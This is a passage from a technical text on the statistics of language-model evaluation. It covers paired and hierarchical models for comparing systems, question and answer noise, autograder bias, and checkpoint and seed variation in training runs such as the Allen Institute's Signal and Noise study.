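where $\delta$ is the true gap and the two $z$ values depend on the significance level and the desired chance of detection. With 15 tests and an 80% chance of detection, 1,497 questions suffice for a gap of about 4.8 points, and the entire field spanned only 5.3. Using all 12,032 questions, for which the answers were already available, would have brought this down to about 1.7 points.

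### The missing question term

Mandujano Reyes's first mixed model had a random effect for subject but none for question. Its standard error for the gap between two systems was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. He attributed this to the missing question effect. Every system had answered questions in every subject, so a subject's overall difficulty had little effect on the gaps. Differences in difficulty between questions within a subject, which pairing is supposed to remove, stayed in the residual.

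The residual variance was 0.183 in this first fit. Adding the question term lowered it to 0.127, with a variance of 0.057 for questions and 0.011 for subjects. The standard error of a gap is $\sqrt{2\times\text{residual variance}/1{,}497}$, so it fell to 1.30 points. The F statistic for overall differences among the systems rose from 3.07 (p = 0.009) to 4.45 (p = 0.0005). Mandujano Reyes suggests checking for a missing item term whenever a mixed model's standard errors for comparisons are close to the unpaired ones.

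Random effects narrow the intervals here because every system answers every question, whereas in the GPT-3.5 study they widened the intervals because each university belonged to only one tier. An analyst who adds a random effect for the grouping without checking which design applies can get a standard error that is too large or too small.

### Gaps that vary by subject

The standard error of 1.30 points still depends on the assumption that gaps don't vary systematically between subjects. If the gap between two systems had a standard deviation of three points across subjects, the paired standard error for a claim about new subjects would rise from 1.28 to about 1.5 points, and only the largest of the 15 gaps would remain significant after correction.

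Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives evidence that gaps do vary. He calls a gap resolved if it is at least 2.8 standard errors wide, because a benchmark of the same size would detect a true gap of that width 80% of the time. Among the top ten systems on the full MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved when he treated questions as independent, and six were unresolved when he allowed for clustering by subject. With clustering, two gaps that had been comfortably resolved would have taken more than three times as many questions to resolve.

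As with the 100 items, the right standard error depends on the claim. It is the unclustered one for a claim about these 14 subjects and the clustered one for a claim about new subjects, of which 14 are a fairly small sample.

Kotawala also found that, across 40 pairs on another leaderboard, an unpaired sample-size formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is paired.

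### Question noise and answer noise

Pairing cancels the difficulty that two systems share. Wang divides the variance that remains into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A-B\mid x]\big)+\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A-B\mid x]\big)$$

The first part is question noise (Wang's "data noise"), the variation in the expected gap from one question $x$ to another. The second is answer noise ("prediction noise"), the variation between runs on the same question.

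In the earlier 100-item example, question noise made up two thirds of the variance of a single score, so repeating runs helped little. When two similar systems are compared, answer noise is often larger than question noise, so repeating runs helps more. This is because pairing removes much of the question noise but none of the answer noise, since the two systems' runs are independent once the question is fixed. Wang measured both kinds of noise for a very large number of pairs of systems and found that answer noise was usually larger.

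His figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, show how pairing and averaging over runs work together for a typical pair of systems with accuracy near 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one run | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2% | 2–4% |

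Wang found a similar pattern when he compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. In a paired analysis with one answer per problem, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The standard error from question noise in these data was only about a sixth of that from answer noise, so averaging 36 answers per problem would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

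Miller's full sample-size formula makes the same division and can help evaluators choose between adding questions and adding runs. In one of his hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The six-system comparison had one answer per question, so its residual variance mixes the two kinds of noise and cannot be used to estimate how much extra runs would have helped.

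Averaging a few runs per question doesn't remove all the answer noise. With five runs, a fifth of it remains, and an analyst who doesn't subtract this will overestimate the question noise. In Wang's test on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% with five runs per problem, even when he resampled 2,000 problems. Adding problems doesn't help, because the same bias is present in all of them.

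Wang also offers a shortcut for readers of published results. The paired standard error of a gap is often close to the ordinary standard error of one system's score. For the six systems, the shortcut would have given 1.1 or 1.2 points instead of about 1.3, which is close enough for a first look. It works less well near chance level on multiple-choice tests, where guesses are nearly independent.

Averaging over many runs can make very small differences statistically significant. If one system has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough runs will detect the difference. Yet both would score 100% if they answered each question many times and submitted their most common answer. The size of the difference and how people will use the systems therefore matter, as well as the p-value.

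### The UK AI Security Institute's hierarchical models

Evaluations of agents rarely look like MMLU-Pro. They may have a few dozen expensive tasks in several domains, with different numbers of runs for each system. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software package for such data, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The name stands for hierarchical Bayesian modelling of evaluation statistics.

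The framework uses generalized linear models, which relate an outcome such as pass or fail to a sum of effects on a suitable scale, here log-odds. For systems $i$ tested on benchmarks $l$ within domains $j$, one of its statistical models is

$$k_{ijl}\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n_{ijl},\,p_{ijl}),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p_{ijl})=\mu+\sigma_1z_i+\sigma_2z_{ij}+\sigma_3z_{ijl}$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct answers out of $n$. Each $z$ has a standard normal distribution, and the $\sigma$ values determine how much systems, domains and benchmarks vary. In a Bayesian analysis, every unknown quantity has a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The overall level $\mu$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts accuracy between about 12% and 88% with 95% probability. Each $\sigma$ has a half-normal prior (a normal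 distribution restricted to positive values) with scale 0.1. Updating these priors with the data gives posterior distributions, and the interval estimate is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

Luettgau and colleagues first used a simpler version of this statistical model to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. They estimated its accuracy at 47% (44–49%) for coding and 84% (83–85%) for reasoning. They then compared it with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and GPT-4o was clearly better on two. On DS-1000, a data-science coding test, the intervals were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they were 80–83% and 75–78%.

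They argue that conventional standard errors were too narrow and would encourage overconfidence, but they compared one standard error with a 95% interval, which is naturally about twice as wide. The ordinary 95% interval for coding, 0.47 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 44% to 50%, and the one for reasoning from 83% to 85%. The hierarchical fit therefore made almost no difference to these intervals, as one would expect with more than a thousand items in each domain.

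The hierarchical model did change the overall score. Pooling all items gives about 78%, mostly because there were five times as many reasoning items as items in the other domain. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two domain scores, and a simple average of those scores would give the same result. Which figure is better depends on whether the evaluator wants to weight items or domains equally.

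The comparison with GPT-4o is also less precise than it could be. Both systems attempted the same items, but the statistical model uses only totals for each benchmark and has no item term, so it cannot use the pairing to gain precision. Luettgau and colleagues judge differences by whether two 95% intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference directly. Two equally wide intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

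Their rule for equivalence has the opposite problem of being too lenient, because it treats two systems as equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. A system that solves five of ten tasks has an interval of roughly 20% to 80%, so the rule would call it equivalent to almost any middling system with a precise interval. A better method is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between the systems and check whether its whole interval falls within a range of differences too small to matter.

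### A shrinkage example

Partial pooling has much more effect when data are scarce. Suppose a system's accuracy averages 60% over many domains, with a standard deviation of 10 points between domains. In a new domain it solves three of ten tasks. The variance between domains is 0.01, and the sampling variance of a score from ten tasks is about 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024. The weight on the new domain's own data is

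$$w=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.024}\approx0.29$$

and the partially pooled estimate is 0.60 + 0.29 × (0.30 − 0.60), or about 51%. Its standard error is 8 points, compared with 15 for the ten tasks alone. If the system had solved 300 of 1,000 tasks, the weight would be 0.98 and the estimate 31%.

If domains differ by a standard deviation of only two percentage points, the weight on the ten tasks falls to 0.016. The estimate is then just below 60%, and the three successes out of ten barely affect it. HiBayES's half-normal prior with scale 0.1 implies roughly this much variation. Its mean is 0.08 on the log-odds scale, or about two percentage points at this accuracy.

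Real domains can differ far more than that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding and reasoning scores were 1.8 apart in log-odds. The model could still fit this difference because thousands of items outweighed the prior, but the prior would have much more influence with ten tasks in each of two domains. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Trying wider priors to see whether the conclusions change is most important in these small evaluations.

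Partial pooling also relies on the domains being exchangeable. If nine domains involve reading comprehension and the tenth involves breaking into computer networks, there is little reason to pull the estimate for the tenth towards the average of the others. An evaluator looking for one unusual and dangerous ability could miss it by doing so.

### Comparing statistical models on agent tasks

The third HiBayES analysis uses GAIA, a set of 165 agent tasks at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 runs, ranging from 789 to 4,664 per system. They tested OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a system works through a problem before answering.

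Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1, because a system tended to pass or fail the same task every time. This produces overdispersion, which the researchers handled with a beta-binomial distribution:

$$k\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(n,\theta),\qquad \theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(p\varphi,(1-p)\varphi\big)$$

The expected success rate $p$ depends on the system, the task, its difficulty and the reasoning effort. The actual rate $\theta$ varies around $p$ and tends towards 0 or 1 when $\varphi$ is small. Two runs of the same system on the same task at the same effort have a correlation of $1/(\varphi+1)$ around the expected rate. If $\varphi$ is 1, for example, the design effect for ten runs is 5.5, so the ten runs provide about as much information about $p$ as two independent runs.

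According to the published equations, the ordinary binomial version already had an effect for each task. The beta distribution adds a separate success rate for each combination of system, task and effort, so one system can do unusually well on a task that is hard for others. This is the interaction between system and item in the variance-component model.

Luettgau and colleagues chose between candidate statistical models using the widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data by rewarding fit and penalizing flexibility. The beta-binomial version with reasoning effort did better than the binomial versions with and without effort. The researchers conclude that effort affects success, but the best version includes both effort and the beta distribution, while the simplest includes neither. Comparing two versions that differ only in effort would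 be a cleaner test.

The estimated slopes are more informative. More effort improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels and o1's on easy and medium tasks, but had no clear effect on o1's results on hard tasks. The other two systems ran at only one effort setting, so their near-zero slopes don't measure the effect of effort.

The criterion is also limited here to estimating predictive accuracy for further results from the same systems and tasks. To find out which version best predicts performance on new tasks, the analyst would have to leave out whole tasks, fit each version to the rest and predict the results on the missing ones.

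### Estimating grader bias in the same fit

Many evaluations use a language model to grade answers. Such an autograder may be too strict or too lenient, and some studies suggest, according to the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, that autograders favour systems from their own family and sometimes longer answers. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, extended the Institute's approach to estimate these biases along with the quality of the systems. For grader $g$ and system $m$, the expected grade depends on

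$$\phi_{gm}=\beta_0+\beta_g+\beta_m+\beta_{gm}$$

This sum lies on a continuous scale, which estimated cutpoints divide into grades from 1 to 10. The term $\beta_g$ is the grader's general leniency, $\beta_m$ is the system's quality, and $\beta_{gm}$ is any special treatment the grader gives that system.

An autograder's general leniency does little harm to comparisons if it is equally strict with both systems, because its strictness cancels on this scale, just as the difficulty of a shared question does. But if it adds half a point to answers from a system in its own model family, the estimated gap between that system and one from another family will be off by half a point, however many answers it grades.

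Adding a second autograder can reveal such a preference but not which grader has it. Suppose graders A and B each favour the system from their own family. The gap between the two systems in A's grades, minus the gap in B's grades, equals the sum of the two preferences. Dividing that sum between the graders requires an outside reference, which is why Dubois and colleagues include human grades.

The same approach can explain why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which suggests they agreed no more than they would by chance. Removing each grader's average leniency raised agreement substantially. The graders had mostly disagreed about how high the grades should be rather than about which answers were better.

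With several graders of each kind, the statistical model partially pools the humans towards a human average and the autograders towards an autograder average. The example has three of each, too few to measure how much graders vary. The humans could reasonably be treated as a sample of possible graders, but the autograders are specific products that someone chose. All the data in these examples are simulated, so they show that the method can recover biases the researchers built in, but not how large the biases of real autograders are.

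### Why a named system is a fixed effect

A fixed effect requires no assumption about how Mandujano Reyes selected the six systems, whereas a random effect requires them to be exchangeable. But three of the six are Mistral models and two are versions of Yi-6B, and anyone who knows Yi-6B's score has reason to expect a similar one from Yi-6B-Chat. The paired standard errors reflect these relationships. Of the 15 pairs, the two Yi systems have the smallest standard error, at 1.13 points, and the five largest all involve Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, the only system from its family. The mixed model gives every pair the same standard error, 1.30 points, so it doesn't capture these differences.

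A random effect for system would have shrunk the largest gap from 5.3 to about 4.1 points. With equal amounts of data for each system, partial pooling keeps about 1 − 1/F of every gap, which here is 1 − 1/4.45, or 78%. The estimated standard deviation between systems is about 1.7 points, but with only six systems the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 4.6. Mandujano Reyes also picked the systems because their scores were close, so the 1.7 points largely reflect his selection and are weak evidence of how much language models of this size differ.

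Luettgau and colleagues nevertheless model the effects of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as draws from a common distribution. Two systems give only one difference for estimating the variance between them, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. This did little harm with thousands of items, but with few data it would pull the estimates for two specific products towards each other without good reason. An analyst can avoid this by giving each system its own effect with a wide prior and keeping partial pooling for tasks and domains.

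There is still an argument for pooling systems, because the top system in a ranking usually owes part of its lead to luck, and shrinkage corrects for this on average. Luettgau and colleagues also say that a hierarchical fit makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. In the six-system data, however, the fit would be a much milder correction than Bonferroni. Shrinking the gaps to 78% of their original size would also reduce their standard errors to 88%, so the smallest of the five significant gaps would go from 2.6 standard errors to 2.3. The 95% intervals for all five gaps would still exclude zero, including the two gaps that were not significant after the Bonferroni correction.

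Bonferroni limits the chance of making even one false claim, whereas partial pooling gives intervals that are right on average over a population of systems, if such a population exists and the assumed distribution describes it. Being right on average could be a sensible target for a study of a hundred systems that treats developers and families as further levels, but it is hard to defend for a handful of related products.

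### Paired intervals or a full hierarchical fit

Paired intervals are usually the better choice for comparing two named systems that have both attempted at least several hundred of the same items. They can be calculated from item-level scores in a few lines of code and don't require priors. Each pair's standard error is based on its own data, so there is no need to assume a common variance for all the systems. When items are clustered, Miller's formula also works if items are more tightly correlated in some clusters than in others, provided there are enough clusters.

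Hierarchical fits can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In an early version of one simulation, Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model to weakly clustered pass/fail data, and the software estimated both variance components at zero, which made the fit equivalent to one without clusters. For their Bayesian models, Luettgau and colleagues run four separate simulations of the posterior and confirm that they agree. They also recommend generating data from the priors beforehand to see whether the assumptions are plausible.

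A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when simple pairing cannot use all the data or answer the question. In the GAIA evaluation, the systems had very different numbers of runs, and the researchers wanted to know how reasoning effort and difficulty affected success. A paired interval for each combination would have ignored what the tasks had in common, and many of these intervals would have relied on a normal approximation with too little data. A hierarchical model can also predict success on a new task, with a measure of uncertainty, if that task resembles those in the evaluation.

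An analyst who fits the hierarchical model can still calculate the paired intervals as a check. If the hierarchical standard errors are much larger than the paired ones, the model may be missing an item term. If they are much smaller, the model may hold gaps constant across clusters, or a tight prior may be making the estimates more precise than the data justify.

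## Checkpoints of one training run: the Allen Institute's measurements of noise

The six-system comparison treated each system as a fixed product. Developers also have to choose between ways of making a system, such as two collections of training text. For that choice, a trained model is one sample from the models its recipe could have produced. Training a large model ten times to see how much its scores vary would usually cost far too much. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo language models, has proposed using the variation in scores among the last checkpoints of a single training run as a cheap substitute.

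To test this substitute, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 one-billion-parameter models. Ten differed only in their initialization, the random weights from which training starts, and the other ten only in the order of the training data. The researchers evaluated about 3,200 intermediate checkpoints.

### Four measures of noise

Let $U_i(t)$ be the benchmark score of model $i$ at checkpoint $t$, with $T$ the last checkpoint. For initialization noise, the researchers average each model's last $n$ scores and take the standard deviation of the ten averages:

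$$M_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T-n+1}^{T}U_i(t),\qquad \text{initialization noise}=\mathrm{SD}(M_1,\dots,M_{10})$$

They used the last 20 checkpoints. Data-order noise is the same calculation for the ten models that differ in data order.

Total variation covers the whole of one training run. It is the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next, minus the average improvement:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|U(t)-U(t-1)|-\frac{U(T)-U(0)}{T}$$

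A score that only rises has a total variation of zero. Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the last $n$ scores of one training run, and measuring it requires no extra training. Heineman and colleagues divide it by the average score to compare benchmarks with different scales.

Across benchmarks, checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise correlated closely with the other three measures. The R², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains, was 0.82 for initialization noise, 0.86 for data-order noise and 0.95 for total variation. The researchers therefore adopted checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise as their general definition of noise.

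### The signal-to-noise ratio

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if good and bad models get very different scores on it. Heineman and colleagues define signal as the largest gap between any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's average score. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|/\bar m}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{last } n \text{ checkpoints})/\text{their mean}}$$

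where $m_j$ is the final score of model $j$.

The Allen Institute tested the signal-to-noise ratio on a common decision, in which a developer trains small models on several collections of text and uses the best one to train a large model. The test used 25 collections, which form 300 pairs. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models rank in the same order as the one-billion-parameter models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

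That figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried about 20 measures of signal and kept the one that best predicted decision accuracy in the same data. Several others did almost as well, so the selection probably mattered little. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because even if 25 models were equally good, the largest gap among their scores would average about 3.9 standard deviations with normally distributed noise. A ratio near 4 is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can separate them. The large models' ranking also partly reflects luck, since there was only one model of each size for each collection.

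The Institute's developers used this ratio to choose benchmarks for *Olmo 3* (2025). They calculated it from the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and from ten models built elsewhere. They dropped some benchmarks entirely, including the yes/no test BoolQ, on which models tended to switch back and forth between favouring the more common answer and the less common one.

### Why a high R² does not give the size of the noise

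A developer only needs to rank benchmarks by noise to drop the noisiest ones, and the R² values support using checkpoints for that. But computing a standard error requires the actual size of the variation between training runs. Suppose the standard deviation between initializations is three times the standard deviation between checkpoints on every benchmark. R² would be 1, but a developer who used the checkpoint figure to compare two recipes would get a standard error three times too small. If the ratio were one third instead, the standard error would be three times too large, and R² would still be 1.

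Some of the correlation also comes from properties of the benchmarks that affect every measure. A benchmark with few items is noisy both between checkpoints and between training runs. Dividing by the average score makes all the measures larger on benchmarks where models score close to zero. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) notes that the variance of a pass/fail score is $p(1-p)$, so a four-option test on which a model guesses, with $p$ near 0.25, appears less noisy than one with $p$ near 0.5, even if training is no more stable on the first test.

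Direct comparisons of the size of seed noise and checkpoint noise are less common. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.25 points, about half the 0.5 points the study reports across checkpoints for this set-up. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the baseline varied by 1.6 points between seeds, and the measured effect of the training method changed from −0.3 to +0.9. A single conversion factor from checkpoint noise to seed noise is therefore unlikely to work for every benchmark.

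The variances from initialization and data order may not add up either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss (the model's prediction error on text) was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two contributions were independent, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs of each kind are too few to be sure of the difference, but the paper cites earlier findings that a small disturbance can cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. An analyst who added Heineman and colleagues' two variances might therefore count much of the variation twice.

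### Autocorrelation between checkpoints

To decide how many checkpoints to use, Heineman and colleagues assume that their scores are independent. But neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so if a model is unusually good at a benchmark at one checkpoint, it may still be unusually good at the next. This correlation between successive values is called autocorrelation. In the simplest statistical model of it, the first-order autoregressive model, the deviation $u_t$ from the training run's current level is

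$$u_t=\varphi u_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is new, independent noise. Scores $k$ checkpoints apart then have correlation $\varphi^k$. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025) makes the same assumption for a long sequence of simulated electoral maps.

The effective sample size for the average of $n$ correlated values, as given in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), is

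$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D},\qquad D=1+2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\rho_1+\left(1-\tfrac{2}{n}\right)\rho_2+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}\,\rho_{n-1}\right]$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. With $\rho_k=\varphi^k$ and a long series, this simplifies to $n(1-\varphi)/(1+\varphi)$. For 30 checkpoints and $\varphi=0.8$, it gives 30 × 0.2/1.8, or about 3.

| φ | 30 checkpoints are worth (short formula) | 30 checkpoints are worth (full formula) | Average change between neighbours, in standard deviations |
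|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 0.36 |

These values of $\varphi$ are illustrative, and a laboratory can estimate its own from the correlation between neighbouring scores. The last column gives a rough check for normally distributed scores with no trend. If neighbouring scores differ by half a standard deviation on average, $\varphi$ is probably about 0.8. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't solve the problem, because closer checkpoints are more alike and $\varphi$ rises.

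Autocorrelation also makes the noise look smaller than it is. At $\varphi=0.8$, the variance among 30 successive checkpoints averages only 77% of its long-run value, because the run of checkpoints is too short for the scores to cover their full range. Autocorrelation also complicates the comparison with initialization noise. That measure averages 20 checkpoints to remove checkpoint noise, but at $\varphi=0.8$ about a third of the checkpoint noise's variance would remain. The two measures would then be correlated partly because they contain the same fluctuations.

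Heineman and colleagues checked their choice of $n$ by drawing random subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model and comparing each subset's standard deviation with that of all 30. They couldn't have detected autocorrelation this way, because they drew the checkpoints without regard to order and took the standard deviation of all 30 as correct.

In the same test, the standard deviation of five checkpoints' MMLU scores was less than twice that of all 30 in only 83% of draws, whereas on most benchmarks it nearly always was. One extreme outlier would produce this pattern. Five random checkpoints have an 83% chance of missing it, and any five that include it would have a standard deviation about 2.4 times that of all 30. A single aberrant checkpoint therefore probably produced most of the measured noise on MMLU, which would help explain why the benchmark's relative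 noise was 0.023 for this model and only 0.006 for the 13-billion-parameter one. A plot of the scores would show such an outlier.

### Separating a learning trend from fluctuation

Models are usually still learning while their developers save checkpoints, so a score contains a trend as well as fluctuation:

$$U(t)=g(t)+u_t$$

The standard deviation of scores across checkpoints combines random fluctuation with any underlying trend. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a science test, spanned 1.7 points over its final 30 checkpoints. Independent fluctuation around a constant level would typically produce that range if its standard deviation were about 0.4 points. A steady climb of 1.7 points with no fluctuation would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the range and standard deviation alone can't distinguish the two cases.

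An analyst can fit a line or smooth curve to the scores and use the spread around it as the noise. This works if the fluctuations are short compared with the series. With 30 checkpoints and a high $\varphi$, a slow fluctuation can look just like a trend, and the fitted curve will follow it, which leaves it out of the noise estimate.

Repeating the training run better separates a real trend from a chance fluctuation, because only the trend should recur. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At every size except the largest, median accuracy fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000. In a single run, this drop could have been a long chance fluctuation. Because it appears in the median of ten runs, it is much more likely to reflect how these small models learn.

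The size of the fluctuations can also change during training. Towards the end, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that scores were noisy from step to step while the learning rate was constant. Noise measured in that phase may overstate the noise at the end, so an estimate from the end may be too low for comparing models halfway through training.

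### When averaging checkpoints helps

For a fixed set of items, the variance of an average over $S$ training runs, each with an effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$ of checkpoints, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{S\,n_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance component for training seeds and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of checkpoints around their training run's level. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5 points and $\varphi$ is 0.8. One checkpoint from one training run then estimates the recipe's average with a standard error of 0.71 points. Averaging 30 checkpoints from that run reduces the standard error to 0.56, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.50. Two training runs with one checkpoint each give a standard error of 0.50.

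Averaging therefore helps most when checkpoint noise is large compared with seed noise. In Heineman and colleagues' test, averaging the final checkpoints of both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, or about seven more correct pairs out of 300. On individual benchmarks, the changes were mostly within a point and sometimes negative. Smoothing also improved predictions of the final ranking at almost every step of training.

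In the SWE-bench comparison described earlier, averaging five checkpoints gave Wang stronger evidence that two training runs differed. That evidence is weaker support for the claim that one training method is better, because the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

Averages also lag behind a rising score. If accuracy rises by 0.05 points per checkpoint, the average of the last 20 checkpoints is almost half a point below the final level. This bias cancels when the two models being compared are improving at the same rate, but it favours a model that has stopped improving over one that is still improving. If a developer releases the final checkpoint, customers need that checkpoint's own score rather than an average that includes earlier checkpoints.

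Averaging the weights of checkpoints is different from averaging their scores. *WSM* (2025) describes this kind of merging as a way to smooth out optimization noise. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), merging the model's last six checkpoints, which were only 25 training steps apart, produced a model that was consistently stronger than any of them. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, merging helped while the learning rate was constant, but most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. A merged model is a new system, and evaluators have to test it directly because the average score of the original checkpoints can underestimate its score.

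### Studies that repeat the training itself

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early large study of this kind, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialization and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They calculated the standard deviation across the ten models at each checkpoint, then averaged the results. Because they didn't smooth the scores first, their measure of seed variation includes fluctuations between checkpoints, unlike the Allen Institute's measure.

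Madaan and colleagues concluded that seed variation was generally well below the 95% confidence interval from sampling items. But they compared one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. Dividing their intervals by 1.96 gives a fairer comparison:

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Standard error from sampling items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
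| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Seed variation was larger on five of the 14 tests in the full study, including three of those shown here. It matters even more when two recipes are tested on the same items, because pairing removes much of the sampling error but none of the seed variation.

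Seed variation can be much larger in fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of fine-tuning a model to reason in Greek, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. If the ±3.4 points mentioned earlier is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of these scores, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times the standard error from sampling items.

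They calculated that detecting their largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe. The formula is

$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the difference. But their 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and putting its ends into the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 seeds. Three training runs were enough to show that single-run differences were unreliable, but not enough to plan the next experiment.

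A normal distribution may also describe these scores poorly. Two training runs had similar scores, but the third did much worse on logic and failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions. That looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. The researchers still accepted only one accuracy difference between recipes, a gap of 6.9 points, which came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

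Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, planned for repeated training from the start. They asked whether a small language model that sees evidence for a grammatical rule in one language will apply it in English. The rule is that a verb agrees with its subject and not with the nearest noun. They combined two levels of evidence, three degrees of shared vocabulary and four first languages into 24 conditions, with three seeds each, for 72 training runs. Each model then judged 50,400 pairs of English sentences from a test called CLAMS. In the notation used earlier, their statistical model for a correct answer is

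$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct})=\mu_c+b_i+a_s$$

where $\mu_c$ is the fixed effect of the condition, $b_i$ the random effect of the item and $a_s$ the random effect of the training run.

With Russian as the first language and the vocabulary fully shared, evidence for the rule raised accuracy by 1.04 points. Each condition has 151,200 answers. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.18 points, and the effect would appear to be more than five standard errors from zero. But when the model includes a random effect for each training run, the 95% interval on the log-odds scale is −0.02 to 0.17, which includes zero. The effect for German, 1.68 points, remained credible.

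The widths of these intervals imply a standard deviation between training runs of about 0.9 points. Three seeds would normally give a very poor estimate of it, but Yamaguchi and colleagues assume the standard deviation is the same in all 24 conditions, so the 72 training runs together provide 48 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the variance). With 48 degrees of freedom, a standard 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.83 to 1.25 times the estimate, compared with 0.52 to 6.3 times for three seeds alone. The assumption would fail if some conditions were prone to collapse, as the Greek fine-tuning may have been.

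The statistical model also leaves out interactions between training runs and items. In *PolyPythias*, models of the same size from different seeds had similar accuracy, but the agreement between their individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences on individual items largely average out over 50,400 items. Differences between grammatical constructions matter more, because a training run may be good at one and bad at another, and CLAMS contains only four constructions.

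*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses the same kind of pooling for 16 combinations of training ingredients. Fifteen combinations had two training runs each and one had five, so the pooled estimate has 19 degrees of freedom. The estimated standard deviation of the loss is 0.0036. The researchers had first estimated it from one run per combination, using a method that assumes most ingredients have no effect, and got 0.0102, nearly three times as large.

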